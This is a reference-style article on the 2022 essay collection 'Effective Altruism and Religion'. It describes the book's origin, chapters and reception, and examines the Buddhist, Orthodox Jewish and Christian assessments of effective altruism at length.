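# Effective Altruism and Religion: Synergies, Tensions, Dialogue (2022)

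## How the book came about, what it contains and how it was received

*Effective Altruism and Religion: Synergies, Tensions, Dialogue* (2022) is a collection of ten essays on what religious ethics and effective altruism can learn from each other and what each has to reject in the other. Its editors were Dominic Roser of the University of Fribourg, and Stefan Riedener and Markus Huppenbauer of the University of Zurich. Nomos published it and made it free to read online. One contributor writes about Buddhism, one about Orthodox Judaism, and most of the others about Christianity.

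### Effective altruism in outline

Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and acting on the answer. Calvin Baker, whose chapter opens the collection, takes this two-part definition from William MacAskill, the philosopher who founded the movement with Toby Ord. The "resources" that effective altruists try to use well include anything a person may permissibly spend on doing good, so time spent on research counts, not only money. The definition limits the search to the most good that people can do without violating side-constraints such as human rights.

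Baker lists four main causes: global health and poverty, the welfare of animals (especially on factory farms), the long-term future of humanity, and research into priorities. To choose among them, effective altruists compare whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or extinction risk, and decide where resources do the most good. This is called cause prioritisation. They usually ask how large a problem is, how much difference extra effort would make, and how many people already work on it. When results are uncertain, they calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it is better than a project certain to save 50.

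Such reasoning has led many effective altruists to longtermism, the view that setting a good course for the very long-term future matters most today. If future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, even a slight reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) has a very high expected value. Not everyone in the movement agrees. Rethink Priorities found in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) that highly engaged members give more weight to risks from artificial intelligence and to animal welfare, while less engaged members care more about climate change, global health and poverty.

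Several of the book's disputes stem from the disagreement between consequentialists, who hold that acts are right or wrong by their outcomes alone, and deontologists, who hold that some duties and prohibitions stand whatever the outcome. Suppose someone could steal from a careless millionaire and buy mosquito nets that save several children from malaria. A strict consequentialist has to approve of the theft if the world really is better for it once every side effect is counted, but a deontologist can still condemn it. Outcomes can be judged by welfarism, the view that they are good or bad only by how well individuals fare, and by impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever and wherever the individual is.

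Where does EA stand between the two camps? Baker answers with four principles:

- We have reason to promote the welfare of every being whose interests count morally, and this reason sometimes, though not always, overrides others.
- When we act on that reason we should, all else equal, get the most welfare from each unit of resources, impartially considered.
- Only a rigorous evaluation of the relevant evidence should inform the attempt.
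- We should not stake everything on one ethical theory, and should avoid what common-sense morality condemns as seriously wrong, even where it would maximise welfare.

Baker added the last principle to those on earlier lists, and under his version an effective altruist would not take the millionaire's money. This principle makes the movement a good deal easier for religious believers to accept than plain consequentialism, since believers who follow commandments already think some acts are forbidden.

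### The gap the editors saw

EA developed outside religion. Its leaders rarely give religious reasons for what they do, as Roser and Riedener observe in the introduction, and 86 per cent of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey were non-religious, agnostic or atheist. The newest figure, which Willem Sleegers and David Moss report in *EA Survey 2022*, is 79.81 per cent. 3,567 people completed that survey, and Sleegers and Moss found no significant change since 2019. The organisers left religion out of the 2024 survey to save space, as they explained in reply to a reader's question, *What is the breakdown by religion?*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. These percentages describe only people who chose to answer, and nobody can tell how representative they are because the true make-up of the movement is unknown.

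Religious people and organisations have long done charitable work, and the editors saw effective altruism (EA) as a secular newcomer to it. Longtermism brought EA closer still to religion, because few people outside religious circles had given sustained attention to the end of humanity or to a radically better age to come. By 2022 there was an active community of Christian effective altruists, a Facebook group for Buddhists and an initiative for Jews. But apart from some broader work on utilitarianism and Peter Singer, the philosopher whom the editors call the movement's father figure, they found only a handful of academic articles on EA and faith, and their footnote lists four. Singer had met fierce religious opposition over bioethics, but not over his views on global poverty.

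The editors wanted religious believers and effective altruists to question each other. Believers might learn from what EA teaches about efficiency, much of which does not depend on any particular idea of the good, or they might find some of its positions wrong and even dangerous. Effective altruists might find concepts, justifications and practical experience in religious traditions. The introduction also raises the possibility that EA is quasi-religious for those whose whole lives it directs.

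Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton and a Christian, wrote the foreword. When she first heard of EA, she assumed it was a Christian movement, an attempt to obey the command to love one's neighbour or to follow Jesus's advice to the rich man to sell his possessions and give to the poor. She then found that many Christians distrusted it, and she sums up the two worries she heard most often as "Not human enough, and too human." The first was that saving the most lives per dollar turns humanity into a mass to be weighed and measured, with no room to love a neighbour as an individual made in God's image, who deserves attention whatever the cost of helping. The second was that people on the movement's fringe, who hope to extend human life indefinitely or colonise other planets, seemed to look for salvation in human progress.

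These complaints have different targets, so they need separate replies. A defender of malaria charities can answer that every life in the total is an individual life, and that counting is a way of leaving nobody out. That doesn't answer a Christian who objects to placing ultimate hope in a technological future. The objection to utopia, in turn, is not a reason to ignore cost-effectiveness when buying mosquito nets.

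Buchak is equally frank about effective altruists' suspicion of religion. Some think religious people prefer tradition, authority or superstition to evidence. Others fear that concern for eternal things breeds complacency about hunger and disease. She explains that religion and EA are each meant to be the one aim around which a person organises life, so each looks like a rival to the other. Yet both condemn the ordinary way of living in rich countries, and both tell people to care far more about those outside their own circle. Earlier Christian books had urged readers to give more (Ronald Sider's *Rich Christians in an Age of Hunger*) or to give more shrewdly (Bruce Wydick's *Shrewd Samaritan*), but Buchak knew of nothing that dealt directly with religious commitment and the movement called EA.

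### From a workshop to a book

The essays began at a workshop, "Religious Perspectives on Effective Altruism", at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland in the late summer of 2019. The contributors presented every chapter there except Baker's. Huppenbauer, who had helped organise the workshop, died unexpectedly in the summer of 2020. He had meant to revise his public talk for the collection. The surviving editors instead printed a translated transcript of it, asking readers to bear in mind that he never had the chance to polish it. They also say that they sometimes disagreed profoundly about the promise of EA with Huppenbauer, who is one of the book's sharper critics of the movement.

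Nomos published *Effective Altruism and Religion* in January 2022 as volume 23 of a series on religion, economy and politics. All 254 pages are free to download from the publisher's website.

The introduction's account of EA's influence predates the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. To show that a movement of a couple of thousand people already had real influence, the editors mention Ord's advice to the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British prime minister's office. They also mention FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then believed to be the richest person under thirty, who in their words "became wealthy precisely in order to promote effective altruist aims." Roser and Riedener kept the line about him when the website Canopy Forum published a modified version of the introduction on 30 September 2022. FTX collapsed about six weeks later, and a court eventually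 sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. In June 2024, Christianity Today opened an article introducing EA to Christians, *What Silicon Valley's New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong*, with the prison sentences in the FTX case.

The book came too early for its editors to know about the scandal or for any contributor to discuss it. The editors' point about influence still holds, though it is not much of a recommendation. Baker comes closest to the subject with his principle against doing serious wrong for the sake of the good, but he was answering a theoretical question about how EA can respect rights at all.

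### The ten chapters

The editors arranged the chapters in three blocks. Each chapter in the first block assesses EA from the standpoint of a whole religion. Baker argues that, on a classical Indian Buddhist view, EA's main efforts are futile because those it helps are simply reborn into a cycle of suffering. David Manheim compares EA with halacha, the religious law that binds Orthodox Jews, and concludes that EA can inform the law on charity without guiding or changing it. Roser identifies seven commitments typical of effective altruists and urges Christians to adopt much of what they contain.

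The middle chapters take narrower approaches. Mara-Daria Cojocaru draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that people need partial, particular relationships to learn what is good. Jakub Synowiec interprets "neighbour" in the parable of the Good Samaritan to include everyone now alive. Stefan Höschele compares EA with New Testament ethics through Relational Models Theory, which sorts human relationships into four elementary forms. Kathryn Muyskens finds charitable giving inadequate against systemic injustice and calls for ascetic activism.

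The closing chapters each take up a single theme. Riedener draws on Thomism, the philosophy and theology based on Thomas Aquinas, to argue for preventing human extinction. Robert MacSwain concludes that some effective altruists are saints. Huppenbauer accepts a duty to give, but fears that people for whom improving the world is everything will turn into "morality machines".

Most of the essays focus on Christianity, as the editors point out, although Cojocaru and Muyskens argue more as philosophers than as theologians. No chapter deals with Islam or Hinduism. The "Religion" of the title is broader than ten essays could cover, and conclusions about EA and religion in general would need evidence from well beyond this collection.

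### Reception

Roser announced the book on the EA Forum on 25 January 2022. In his post, *New Publication*, he singled out Riedener's chapter as especially valuable, given how much effective altruists care about extinction, and described the volume as only a start. He also warned that it was an academic book about EA and did not try to win readers over to EA. The early comments were friendly, including some from people who said they were not religious, but most responded to the news of the book rather than to its essays. The EA Forum's reference entry on religion now lists the volume in its short bibliography.

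The Association of Christian Economists' website has a more searching joint review of *Effective Altruism and Religion*, dating from about five years after the workshop. The reviewers concentrate on Roser and Synowiec. They think the central question for Christians is whether EA offers valuable insights and tools for doing good, and like Roser, they firmly answer yes. They suggest that Christianity could in turn give effective altruists a stronger concern for virtue and intention, and a sense of grace that frees people from measuring their own worth by their impact.

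The reviewers' main complaint is that some contributors describe a movement that had already changed. The essays mostly treat EA as a matter of donating money, though it has also shaped the careers of thousands of people. The contributors quote Singer and MacAskill as if they stood for the whole movement and say less about what helping effectively involves in practice. The reviewers found little on longtermism or existential risk, especially from artificial intelligence, and thought many readers would want to know how the logic of maximising applies to evangelism.

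Later figures support the complaint about donations. In the 2024 survey, 26.5 per cent of respondents named effective giving as their main approach to doing good, and slightly more, 28.7 per cent, named full-time work on an impactful cause. Among highly engaged members, 42.4 per cent worked full time on such a cause and 17.4 per cent relied mainly on giving. A critique of EA as a culture of donors therefore applies better to less engaged members than to highly engaged ones. The complaint that longtermism gets too little space is fair, but Riedener devotes a whole chapter to extinction, and Synowiec discusses duties to future people at some length. The lack of attention to artificial intelligence is harder to excuse in hindsight, given how highly the most committed members now rate it.

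### A popular successor

In his 2022 announcement, Roser mentioned a second book that would make the case for EA to Christians, and he hoped to finish it within a couple of months. That summer EA for Christians, the organisation behind the Christian EA community, surveyed 400 practising Christians in the United States and Britain for a book project. The popular book, *All the Lives You Can Change: Effective Altruism for Christians*, by Roser, David Zhang and J.D. Bauman, came out on 28 April 2026.

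*All the Lives You Can Change* is a companion to the essay collection. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman describes the work as translation. He and his co-authors put impartial concern, cause prioritisation and cost-effectiveness into Christian language, then test those ideas against scripture, prayer and belief in a God who acts in history. They address the worry about reducing people to numbers with the slogan "love thy statistic" and insist that each life has its own value. Buchak, who had reported that worry in 2022, endorsed the book, as did MacAskill. An appendix covers evangelism, one of the subjects the economists had missed in the earlier volume.

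Publishers Weekly called *All the Lives You Can Change* a pragmatic guide and predicted that it would inspire "Christian do-gooders". An effective altruist who is not a Christian reviewed it on the EA Forum in *Book Review All the Lives You Can Change*, written in the week of release, and came away more convinced that Jesus would have supported EA.

The most demanding review, *Christians and effective altruism*, appeared on the blog Thing of Things. The reviewer recommends the book as an introduction but objects that its authors adopt priorities that secular people worked out from secular premises. For example, if God will certainly not let humanity die out early, then efforts to prevent extinction have no counterfactual impact, because humanity would survive without them. The authors reply that God may be using those efforts to keep humanity alive. The reviewer points out that God may equally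 use a missionary to save a soul, yet the authors treat evangelism as a field where human planning matters less.

The charge of inconsistency is strong. The argument about zero impact is weaker, because a believer with any doubt that humanity will survive still has a reason to act. The reviewer wanted cause prioritisation that starts from Christian beliefs and follows them wherever they lead, and gives the example of a friend who is a serious Christian and effective altruist. She donates to the Against Malaria Foundation because she thinks it is the most cost-effective way to prevent miscarriages, and she suspects that healing the Great Schism between the Catholic and Orthodox churches may be one of the most important causes.

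## A Buddhist and an Orthodox Jewish assessment

The reviewer at Thing of Things wanted Christians to work out their priorities from their own beliefs. In *Buddhism and effective altruism*, Baker tries something similar for Buddhism by asking what Indian Buddhist philosophers of roughly the first to eighth centuries would think of EA. He takes their belief in rebirth literally.

### Bed nets and the round of rebirth

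Classical Buddhists hold that all sentient beings live within saṃsāra, the round of rebirth, and are reborn as humans, animals, gods or inhabitants of hells according to the ethical quality of their past conduct. No god directs the process, and it has no purpose. Unawakened existence is full of duḥkha, translated as suffering, unsatisfactoriness or dis-ease, which on the whole outweighs life's pleasures and successes. Duḥkha arises from a delusion in which people experience themselves as lasting selves in a world of lasting things, when there are only impermanent events and processes. Awakening means seeing this impermanence directly, which takes long training in meditation and in virtues such as compassion. It ends both duḥkha and rebirth.

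Suppose a charity hands out mosquito nets, and a child who would have died of malaria grows up. Baker counts that as a real improvement, since Buddhists agree that some positions in saṃsāra are better than others. But the child will eventually die, be reborn and face duḥkha again. Political reform has the same limitation, because people who enjoy a more just society will be reborn somewhere else. Even utopia would be no escape, since the gods who live in the heavens of Buddhist cosmology also die and are reborn. Baker calls this the saṃsāric futility problem, and argues that help is ineffective in the long run if it neither addresses duḥkha and delusion nor brings anyone closer to awakening, so the best way to help beings in saṃsāra is to help them leave it.

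"Futility" overstates what the argument establishes, since a temporary benefit is still a benefit. The argument does support the claim that helping people leave the cycle of rebirth, if that is possible, is worth far more than improving one life. Even then, a malaria net may do some good in Buddhist terms. Baker reports a traditional view that only humans can attain awakening in their present life. A child saved from malaria keeps that rare chance, at least where there are teachers to learn from.

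### The tigress and the problem of unawakened judgement

Buddhist literature seems to contain a counterexample. The Jātaka tales are legends about the Buddha's earlier lives as a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening in order to lead all other beings to it. In one tale, he offers his body to a starving tigress who is about to eat her cubs. The gift feeds her but teaches her nothing about awakening. If such help is ineffective, it is unclear why the tradition would praise the gift.

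Baker replies that feeding the tigress spares her one descent into hell, but any being who wanders through saṃsāra for long enough will end up there anyway. The lasting effect is on the giver. A bodhisattva has to develop compassion before he can teach well, and he develops it partly through ordinary kindness, so feeding the tigress is an early stage of a path that later frees others. Once awakened, the Buddha spent decades teaching and founded a monastic order. Baker doesn't think this makes the tigress a mere tool, because she is better off and a beginner has nothing better to give her.

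Baker doubts that a trainee bodhisattva should do worldly good as effectively as possible and therefore join EA, though this would seem to follow. The kindness in the tales is local and improvised, and Buddhists warn that people who have not overcome their own delusion are poor judges of how to help. Helpers can more easily deceive themselves and misjudge cause and effect when the results are further from them. He thinks Buddhists in this tradition would be suspicious of the charity evaluator GiveWell's calculations of lives saved per dollar, and of arguments that advanced AI is among the most likely causes of human extinction this century.

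The warning applies more strongly to the second example. Researchers can compare malaria cases in villages with and without nets and correct their estimates, but they can't correct a forecast of extinction this way.

A donor could help people towards awakening without teaching them, by supporting teachers and monasteries, setting up practice centres built to last, or taking Buddhism to people it would not otherwise reach. Baker finds precedents in the kings who supported monasteries and the missionaries who carried Buddhism to Tibet and East Asia. A patron whose money helps two people become bodhisattvas may do more for other beings than she would by spending her life becoming one herself. Baker also suggests researching which practices work best, for example whether insight meditation alone is as effective as insight combined with calming concentration.

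He admits that the worry about unawakened judgement also applies to these proposals, and precedent only partly resolves it. Disclosing one's attainments is taboo in most Buddhist circles, so researchers would struggle to count awakenings. A Buddhist who distrusts GiveWell's arithmetic should distrust an estimate of awakenings per dollar even more.

### The four principles

Baker then tests the four principles he attributes to EA against Buddhism. His conclusions sometimes differ for its two main branches today, Mahāyāna and Theravāda.

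| EA principle | Buddhist verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the welfare of all who count morally | Too weak for Mahāyāna Buddhists; Theravāda Buddhists give altruism a real place, but how large is unclear | The ideal bodhisattva lives entirely for the awakening of others. Theravāda Buddhists prize compassion but do not expect everyone to take that path. |
| Get the most welfare from each unit of resources, impartially | Accept in a wide range of cases | Impartiality is a Buddhist virtue, and the Mahāyāna philosopher Śāntideva recommends giving up a small benefit for a greater one. |
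| Rely only on a rigorous evaluation of evidence | Accept for means, not for the final goal | The Buddha's word settles what the highest good is. How best to reach it is open to research. |
| Do not stake everything on one ethical theory, and avoid serious wrongs | Reject the hedging, mostly agree about the wrongs | Anyone who doubts that awakening is the best outcome is deluded. Buddhist precepts forbid killing, lying and stealing anyway. |

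Śāntideva also writes that a compassionate person should make one being suffer if this relieves the suffering of many. Baker thinks it uncharitable to read this as general permission to violate rights, since Śāntideva may have meant only advanced bodhisattvas, who can foresee the consequences. The disagreement about hedging is harder to resolve. Effective altruists begin by admitting that they may be wrong about what ultimately matters, while classical Buddhists are uncertain only about how to achieve it.

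### Extinction and the far future

Buddhists have no reason to welcome the end of humanity. If everyone on Earth died, they would be reborn elsewhere in saṃsāra with the same problem as before. Baker thinks Buddhists might even join efforts to reduce existential risk, but only for the instrumental reason that a society with security, teachers and monasteries is unusually favourable to awakening.

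Toby Ord hopes that our descendants will end poverty and injustice, perfect science and art, and spread to every part of the universe they can reach. Classical Buddhists would not share this hope, because they would see it as pursuing existence in saṃsāra for its own sake, and craving for existence is one of the cravings that cause duḥkha. Baker imagines a spacefaring Buddhist society that would expand only out of compassion for aliens and would have far fewer people than Ord's civilisation. If its members learned that no aliens were within reach, they would attain awakening and leave saṃsāra as quickly as possible.

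### What each side might learn

Buddhists have not traditionally asked how to free the most beings with limited resources. Baker would like them to start, including modern Buddhists such as the socially engaged ones who campaign on climate change and injustice. When he tries to answer the question himself, he concludes that a Buddhist community would do more good by strengthening Buddhist institutions than by fighting poverty. An ideal Buddhist society would have no poverty, but governments and charities already spend billions on the problem.

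Effective altruists tend to assume that rival theories of welfare recommend much the same actions. That may be true of the main Western theories, but it is not true once Buddhist theories are included. Effective altruists also tend to assume naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Bed nets are a relative waste of resources if Buddhism is true, and monasteries are if naturalism is true. Baker therefore says that effective altruists must argue for naturalism, and must at least seriously consider whether it is true before they do anything irreversible that makes sense only if it is, such as devoting vast resources to settling other star systems.

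He is right that the assumption needs defending, but any defence short of certainty would leave a problem. Suppose an effective altruist gives the Buddhist picture one chance in a thousand of being true. Escape from an endless series of lives would be worth so much that monasteries might still have a higher expected value than nets. The same calculation would favour any religion that promises an endless good, and they can't all be the top priority. This general difficulty, in which unlikely options with enormous value determine a decision, is known as fanaticism. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2024 paper by Baker on it.

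### How much depends on rebirth

Without rebirth, the futility problem in its original form disappears. The child under the net gains decades of life, and no later birth cancels the gain. Awakening is also worth less, because it spares a person the duḥkha of the rest of one life rather than of indefinitely many lives. Some modern Buddhists would accept this. Lion's Roar's *How Do We Make Sense of Rebirth?* quotes Richard Hayes, who calls rebirth and karma "obstructive doctrines" that Western Buddhists should discard. The claim that craving spoils even fortunate lives survives, and Baker considers it compatible with naturalism. That claim might justify spending on mental training, but training would then have to be judged against malaria prevention on ordinary evidence.

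Giving up rebirth also creates a difficulty for Buddhists. Jan Westerhoff, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, objects that if death ends a person, it also ends duḥkha, so the Buddhist path seems unnecessary. The philosophy blogger Amod Lele addressed this objection in *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (2017). Baker responds in *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?* (2024) that Buddhists need not think unawakened life is bad overall.

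Baker's argument starts from the three traditional kinds of duḥkha: suffering from pain, dissatisfaction when good things change or end, and the unease of depending on conditions beyond our control. In his example, someone walking by a lake sees sunlight break through the clouds and feels grateful to be alive. The experience still involves duḥkha, since the view won't last and part of the mind may want it to be even better. Baker maintains that it is nevertheless good, just as a literary masterpiece with one typo is still a good book. He argues that if single experiences can be good on balance, so can a whole unawakened life, given the right conditions. But he concedes to the pessimists that, from a Buddhist perspective, the total welfare of humanity so far may well have been negative.

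The 2022 chapter's premise that duḥkha predominates across saṃsāra may be true as things stand, but duḥkha need not outweigh the good in every life, and the child with the net may get a life well worth having. The chapter allows that rebirth might be a blessing if life in saṃsāra were good on balance, so the case for escape depends partly on the balance of good and bad in saṃsāra, which could change.

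Baker (2025), in *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives Buddhists another way to defend their priorities. He argues that Theravāda Buddhists can hold that any period of full awakening, however brief, is at least as valuable as any amount of any other good. On his reading, pain does not lower an awakened person's welfare, because the harm lies in aversion to pain, which awakened people do not have.

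Baker applies this to the Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics, the claim that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. A standard argument for it proceeds by small steps, each making lives slightly worse but far more numerous. Theravāda Buddhists can reject the step down from full awakening because it is not small. They cannot give this answer when the series starts with lives that are excellent but unawakened. He suggests that the conclusion is less repugnant in that case, because Buddhists set a high standard for a life worth living.

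If awakening has this special status, a Buddhist could rank monasteries above bed nets even if there were no rebirth and most ordinary lives were good. But Baker acknowledges that his claim about awakening's value goes beyond the traditional sources, and the argument would be useful in practice only if people can attain full awakening.

### The Jewish duty to give

Orthodox Jews have no comparable reason to think a malaria net futile. They differ with effective altruists over whom a donor should help first. Manheim's *Ancient and Modern Conceptions of Charity* first explains how halacha (Jewish law) works, because a better argument alone can't revise it. Biblical law consists of the commands in the five books of Moses and the unwritten laws traditionally traced to Sinai. Rabbis define how these apply and add laws of their own. The main stages in the law's development are the Mishna (about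 200 CE), the Talmud (about 600) and the Shulchan Aruch, a code published in 1565. Later authorities choose between earlier opinions but traditionally do not contradict what an earlier era settled.

The biblical duty comes chiefly from Deuteronomy 15, which forbids people to close their hand to a needy brother. The Shulchan Aruch compares ignoring the poor to worshipping idols, and Manheim attributes this comparison to the belief that all wealth comes from God. In many cases a court can force people to give.

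The rabbinic duty to give a tenth draws on the examples of Abraham and Jacob, who each promised a tenth of what they had or received. Authorities disagree about whether the tithe on income comes from scripture, rabbinic enactment or binding custom. This practice inspired EA's norm of giving 10 per cent.

Although the duty is a command, results matter. If a thief takes the money before it reaches the recipient, the donor has not fulfilled the obligation. Maimonides, the medieval jurist, ranked help that makes a poor person self-supporting above every other kind. He also ruled that a rich person who became poor should receive support at their old standard of living, which the scholar Michael Harris takes as proof that the law is anti-utilitarian. Manheim answers that the Shulchan Aruch puts basic needs first, so such a person has to wait when funds are short.

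### Family, distance and evidence

A donor's own basic needs come first, followed by those of the immediate family, the extended family, the neighbourhood, the city, the poor of Jerusalem and finally people elsewhere. According to Maimonides, knowing that a poor person exists is enough to create a duty to give, even at a distance, though another medieval authority held that the person must be present and asking. Greater need can also take priority over proximity. Manheim cites the rule that people who lack food come before people who lack clothing, which modern rulings extend to other differences in need. He adds that the ancient preference for neighbours may partly reflect how hard it once was to help anyone far away.

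One authority implies that donors must find out where the need is greatest. But Moshe Feinstein, the leading authority of the last generation, ruled that individuals may choose their recipients freely, even if they know that others need the money more. Communal charity funds have less freedom, because their managers must assess needs and distribute the money accordingly.

Suppose a donor earns $50,000 and sets aside $5,000 to give away. Her cousin needs $1,500 for food, her town has a fund for its poor, and a charity abroad distributes malaria nets.

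Under halacha, the cousin's food comes first. For the remaining $3,500, Practical Halacha, a guide to present-day observance, puts the local community before remote ones. But if the town's poor are fed and need only better clothes, the greater need abroad can take precedence. The donor might then send $3,000 to the malaria charity and $500 to the town, though the law doesn't prescribe this split and Feinstein's ruling would let the donor choose another. If the cousin had food but needed help with rent, the cousin's claim would be weaker. In Manheim's reading, one early source may put food for strangers before housing for relatives.

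An effective altruist would compare all three and give the whole $5,000 to the malaria charity if nets do the most good per dollar. The donor could still feed her cousin from the other $45,000, because Baker defines EA as maximising welfare only with what people devote to promoting it. Manheim points out that even the most committed effective altruists provide for their own families first. In practice this resembles halacha, but EA merely permits a donor to put family first, while halacha gives relatives the first claim on charity itself.

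Manheim also never discusses whether the rules he describes apply equally to non-Jews, who make up most of the families that receive malaria nets. The question arises because Deuteronomy refers to "your brother", and one medieval source he quotes refers to "our brother Israelites". Without an answer, the chapter can't show how strong the malaria charity's claim is.

### Informing the law without changing it

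Manheim concludes that EA can inform halacha but not change it. He means that donors can use evidence about charities where the law already lets them choose. Such evidence cannot remove the family's priority or make maximizing total welfare the purpose of the law.

He sees more room for effective altruism to influence communal funds. Halacha requires their managers to avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so if donors come to expect proof of results, providing it could become a religious obligation. He offers this as speculation, and proving cost-effectiveness is much more demanding than keeping honest accounts. Funds must also respect their donors' wishes, and the Shulchan Aruch presumes that donors mean their money for the local poor. Deferring to donors might therefore lead funds to provide better evidence, but it could equally keep the money local.

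Manheim described his own solution in *My Personal Priorities, Charity, Judaism, and Effective Altruism*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 1 December 2023. He gives 10 per cent of his income to charities that evaluators have assessed for effectiveness and that fit his beliefs about giving, including those GiveWell recommends and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. He gives a smaller amount from a separate budget to his synagogue and other local causes, although Jewish law would let him count community organisations towards the tithe. He avoids the choice that the donor with $5,000 had to make only because he can afford to give to both.

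He gives none of the 10 per cent to reducing existential risk, even though he spends most of his working time on it. He sees this work as rational self-interest for himself and his family, with obvious benefits for everyone else, so he does not count it as the charity he promised to give.

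## Three Christian arguments for effectiveness, distant neighbours and preventing extinction

Manheim lets evidence about charities inform Jewish law but not change it. Roser gives effective altruism a larger role for Christians, arguing in "Effective Altruism as Egyptian Gold for Christians" that they should adopt much of it as a tool for loving their neighbours. Jakub Synowiec asks who those neighbours are, and Stefan Riedener asks whether Christians should work to prevent human extinction.

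### Egyptian gold

Roser's title comes from the story in Exodus in which the Israelites took gold, silver and clothing from the Egyptians as they escaped, so they later had gold to build their sanctuary. Augustine used the story to argue that Christians may take whatever is true in pagan thought and put it to better use. Roser applies this argument to EA, which he describes by seven commitments that its adherents hold to varying degrees.

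| Commitment | Meaning | Why Roser thinks Christians need more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Spending significant resources on others | The Bible constantly calls for it, but only a minority of believers give a tenth of their income. |
| Consequentialism | Paying close attention to outcomes | People can hide behind rules. |
| Welfarism | Judging outcomes mainly by how well individuals fare | Some Christians dismiss food and happiness as too materialistic. |
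| Impartiality | Not counting anyone for less because of sex, place, time of birth or species | Tribalism and the hope of favours in return pull people towards those close to them. |
| Effectiveness | Getting the most good from given resources | A better choice of project can multiply the benefit many times. |
| Truthseeking | Working hard to form accurate beliefs | Jesus told people to love God with their minds as well as their hearts. |
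| Rationalism | Relying on evidence, numbers and awareness of bias | Christians avoid useful tools because they associate them with a godless worldview. |

"Consequentialism" is looser here than the strict view that only outcomes matter, which Roser rejects.

The commitments build on each other. Effective altruists want to help others, by which they mean improving welfare impartially. Anyone who cares about outcomes should want as much good as possible from each dollar. Instinct is a poor guide to which projects achieve the most, so effective altruists investigate, and they think rationalist methods are the best way to do so.

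Roser compares how Christians live with how they should live by their faith, and concludes that EA moves them in the right direction in almost every case. He doesn't ask them to hold any of the seven fully. On impartiality, for instance, he finds the Bible mixed. Paul gives some priority to fellow believers, and Jesus says that a person is worth more than many sparrows. But people have so many motives for favouring those close to them, he argues, that nearly everyone should assume they are too partial by both Christian and utilitarian standards.

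This lets Roser avoid a long dispute about ideals. It also makes his case depend on how Christians behave, and he offers little evidence about that. He even cites a literature review suggesting that religion is most often associated with more giving to outsiders and secular organisations. Christians could still fall well short of their ideal, but it would take surveys to show how far.

### Rules as an evasion

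Roser thinks effectiveness is by far the biggest reason why EA matters to Christians. A donor might double or triple what she gives, but by choosing better projects she can sometimes multiply the results by ten, a hundred or more. Roser argues that the Bible says so little about effectiveness because it is a practical insight whose importance depends on circumstances. For most of history people had few means of finding and exploiting such large differences, but today they have data, science and technology.

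He also offers two parables as possible proof texts. In one, Jesus holds up a shrewd manager as an example. In the other, a master gives the most responsibility to the servant who earned the highest return. The historical answer is more convincing, because neither parable is about comparing ways to help the poor. A command to love one's neighbour and new knowledge of what helps are enough to support his conclusion.

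Many Christians distrust EA because they think it neglects moral rules. Roser replies that rule-following can itself be a temptation:

- Simple rules make it easy to feel innocent. Jesus criticised Pharisees who gave God a tenth of their garden herbs but neglected justice.
- Fine distinctions help people lower the demands on themselves, for example by treating harm as forbidden but help as optional. In Matthew 25, Jesus condemns people for what they failed to do.
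- Ideas about what wrongdoers deserve can feed a desire for revenge. A consequentialist sees a point in punishment only if it does some good in future.

These are reasons to be suspicious of how people use rules, but they don't count against the rules themselves. People who reason from outcomes can make excuses too, since someone who wants to break a promise can usually think of a greater good that breaking it would serve. Roser accepts that Christians can't become full consequentialists. The Ten Commandments prohibit particular acts, and forgiveness makes sense only if people can wrong one another. He adds that some good outcomes may not be a human responsibility.

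### Taking control and trusting God

Roser sees a tension between effective altruists, who try to use every opportunity to improve the world, and the Bible, which often praises people for letting go. God tells Gideon to fight with 300 men when 32,000 are available. Jesus points to lilies that do nothing to provide for themselves, and to a farmer whose seed grows while he sleeps.

One reason Roser suggests for this is that God knows more than people do. Another is that trusting God teaches humility and protects overambitious do-gooders from exhaustion. Roser also suggests that some matters may belong to God alone, perhaps including how long humanity lasts. *Control or surrender*, Roser's shorter version of the argument, omits this last suggestion.

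Roser doesn't think the tension should put Christians off EA. Their faith also approves of planning, and most people who don't plan their giving are doing the first good deed that comes along, not leaving it to God. A believer could act like an effective altruist while inwardly trusting God, but Roser thinks this only reduces the problem, because trust that made no difference to action would hardly be serious.

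In a footnote to his own chapter, Riedener takes Roser to imply that Christians may check their brakes somewhat less often than atheists do. He finds this position unstable because he thinks God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it altogether. He can't see why it would justify a certain amount of trust and no more. In an earlier draft, *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), Riedener was unsure whether Roser disagreed with him, but in the published chapter he says that Roser does.

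Partial trust is more stable than Riedener claims. A patient can leave an operation to the surgeon and still drive carefully, because trust can be complete in one area and absent in another. Roser's idea that some matters belong to God is consistent with this, but he gives no method for telling which matters those are. Extinction through war or a laboratory accident would be a poor candidate for leaving to God, since people would cause it. Riedener has the better case on those risks, even though his general objection fails.

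### Who counts as a neighbour

Synowiec starts from the parable of the Good Samaritan. A lawyer who knows that he must love his neighbour as himself asks Jesus who his neighbour is. Jesus tells him about a traveller whom robbers leave half dead. A priest and a Levite walk past, but a Samaritan, from a people most Jews of the time hated, bandages him and pays an innkeeper to look after him. Jesus then asks which of the three proved to be a neighbour, so the lawyer has to think about how to be a neighbour rather than who deserves his love. Synowiec sees a little of EA in the Samaritan, who pays a specialist and promises to come back and settle any further costs.

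Many theologians conclude that everyone on earth is a neighbour. Synowiec builds his argument on a less demanding reading, in which my neighbour is any human being I can personally affect. He bases this reading on the parable of the Good Samaritan, where the wounded man needed help, was human, and was within the Samaritan's reach. The parable never mentions the man's nationality, and nothing in it suggests that the two had met before.

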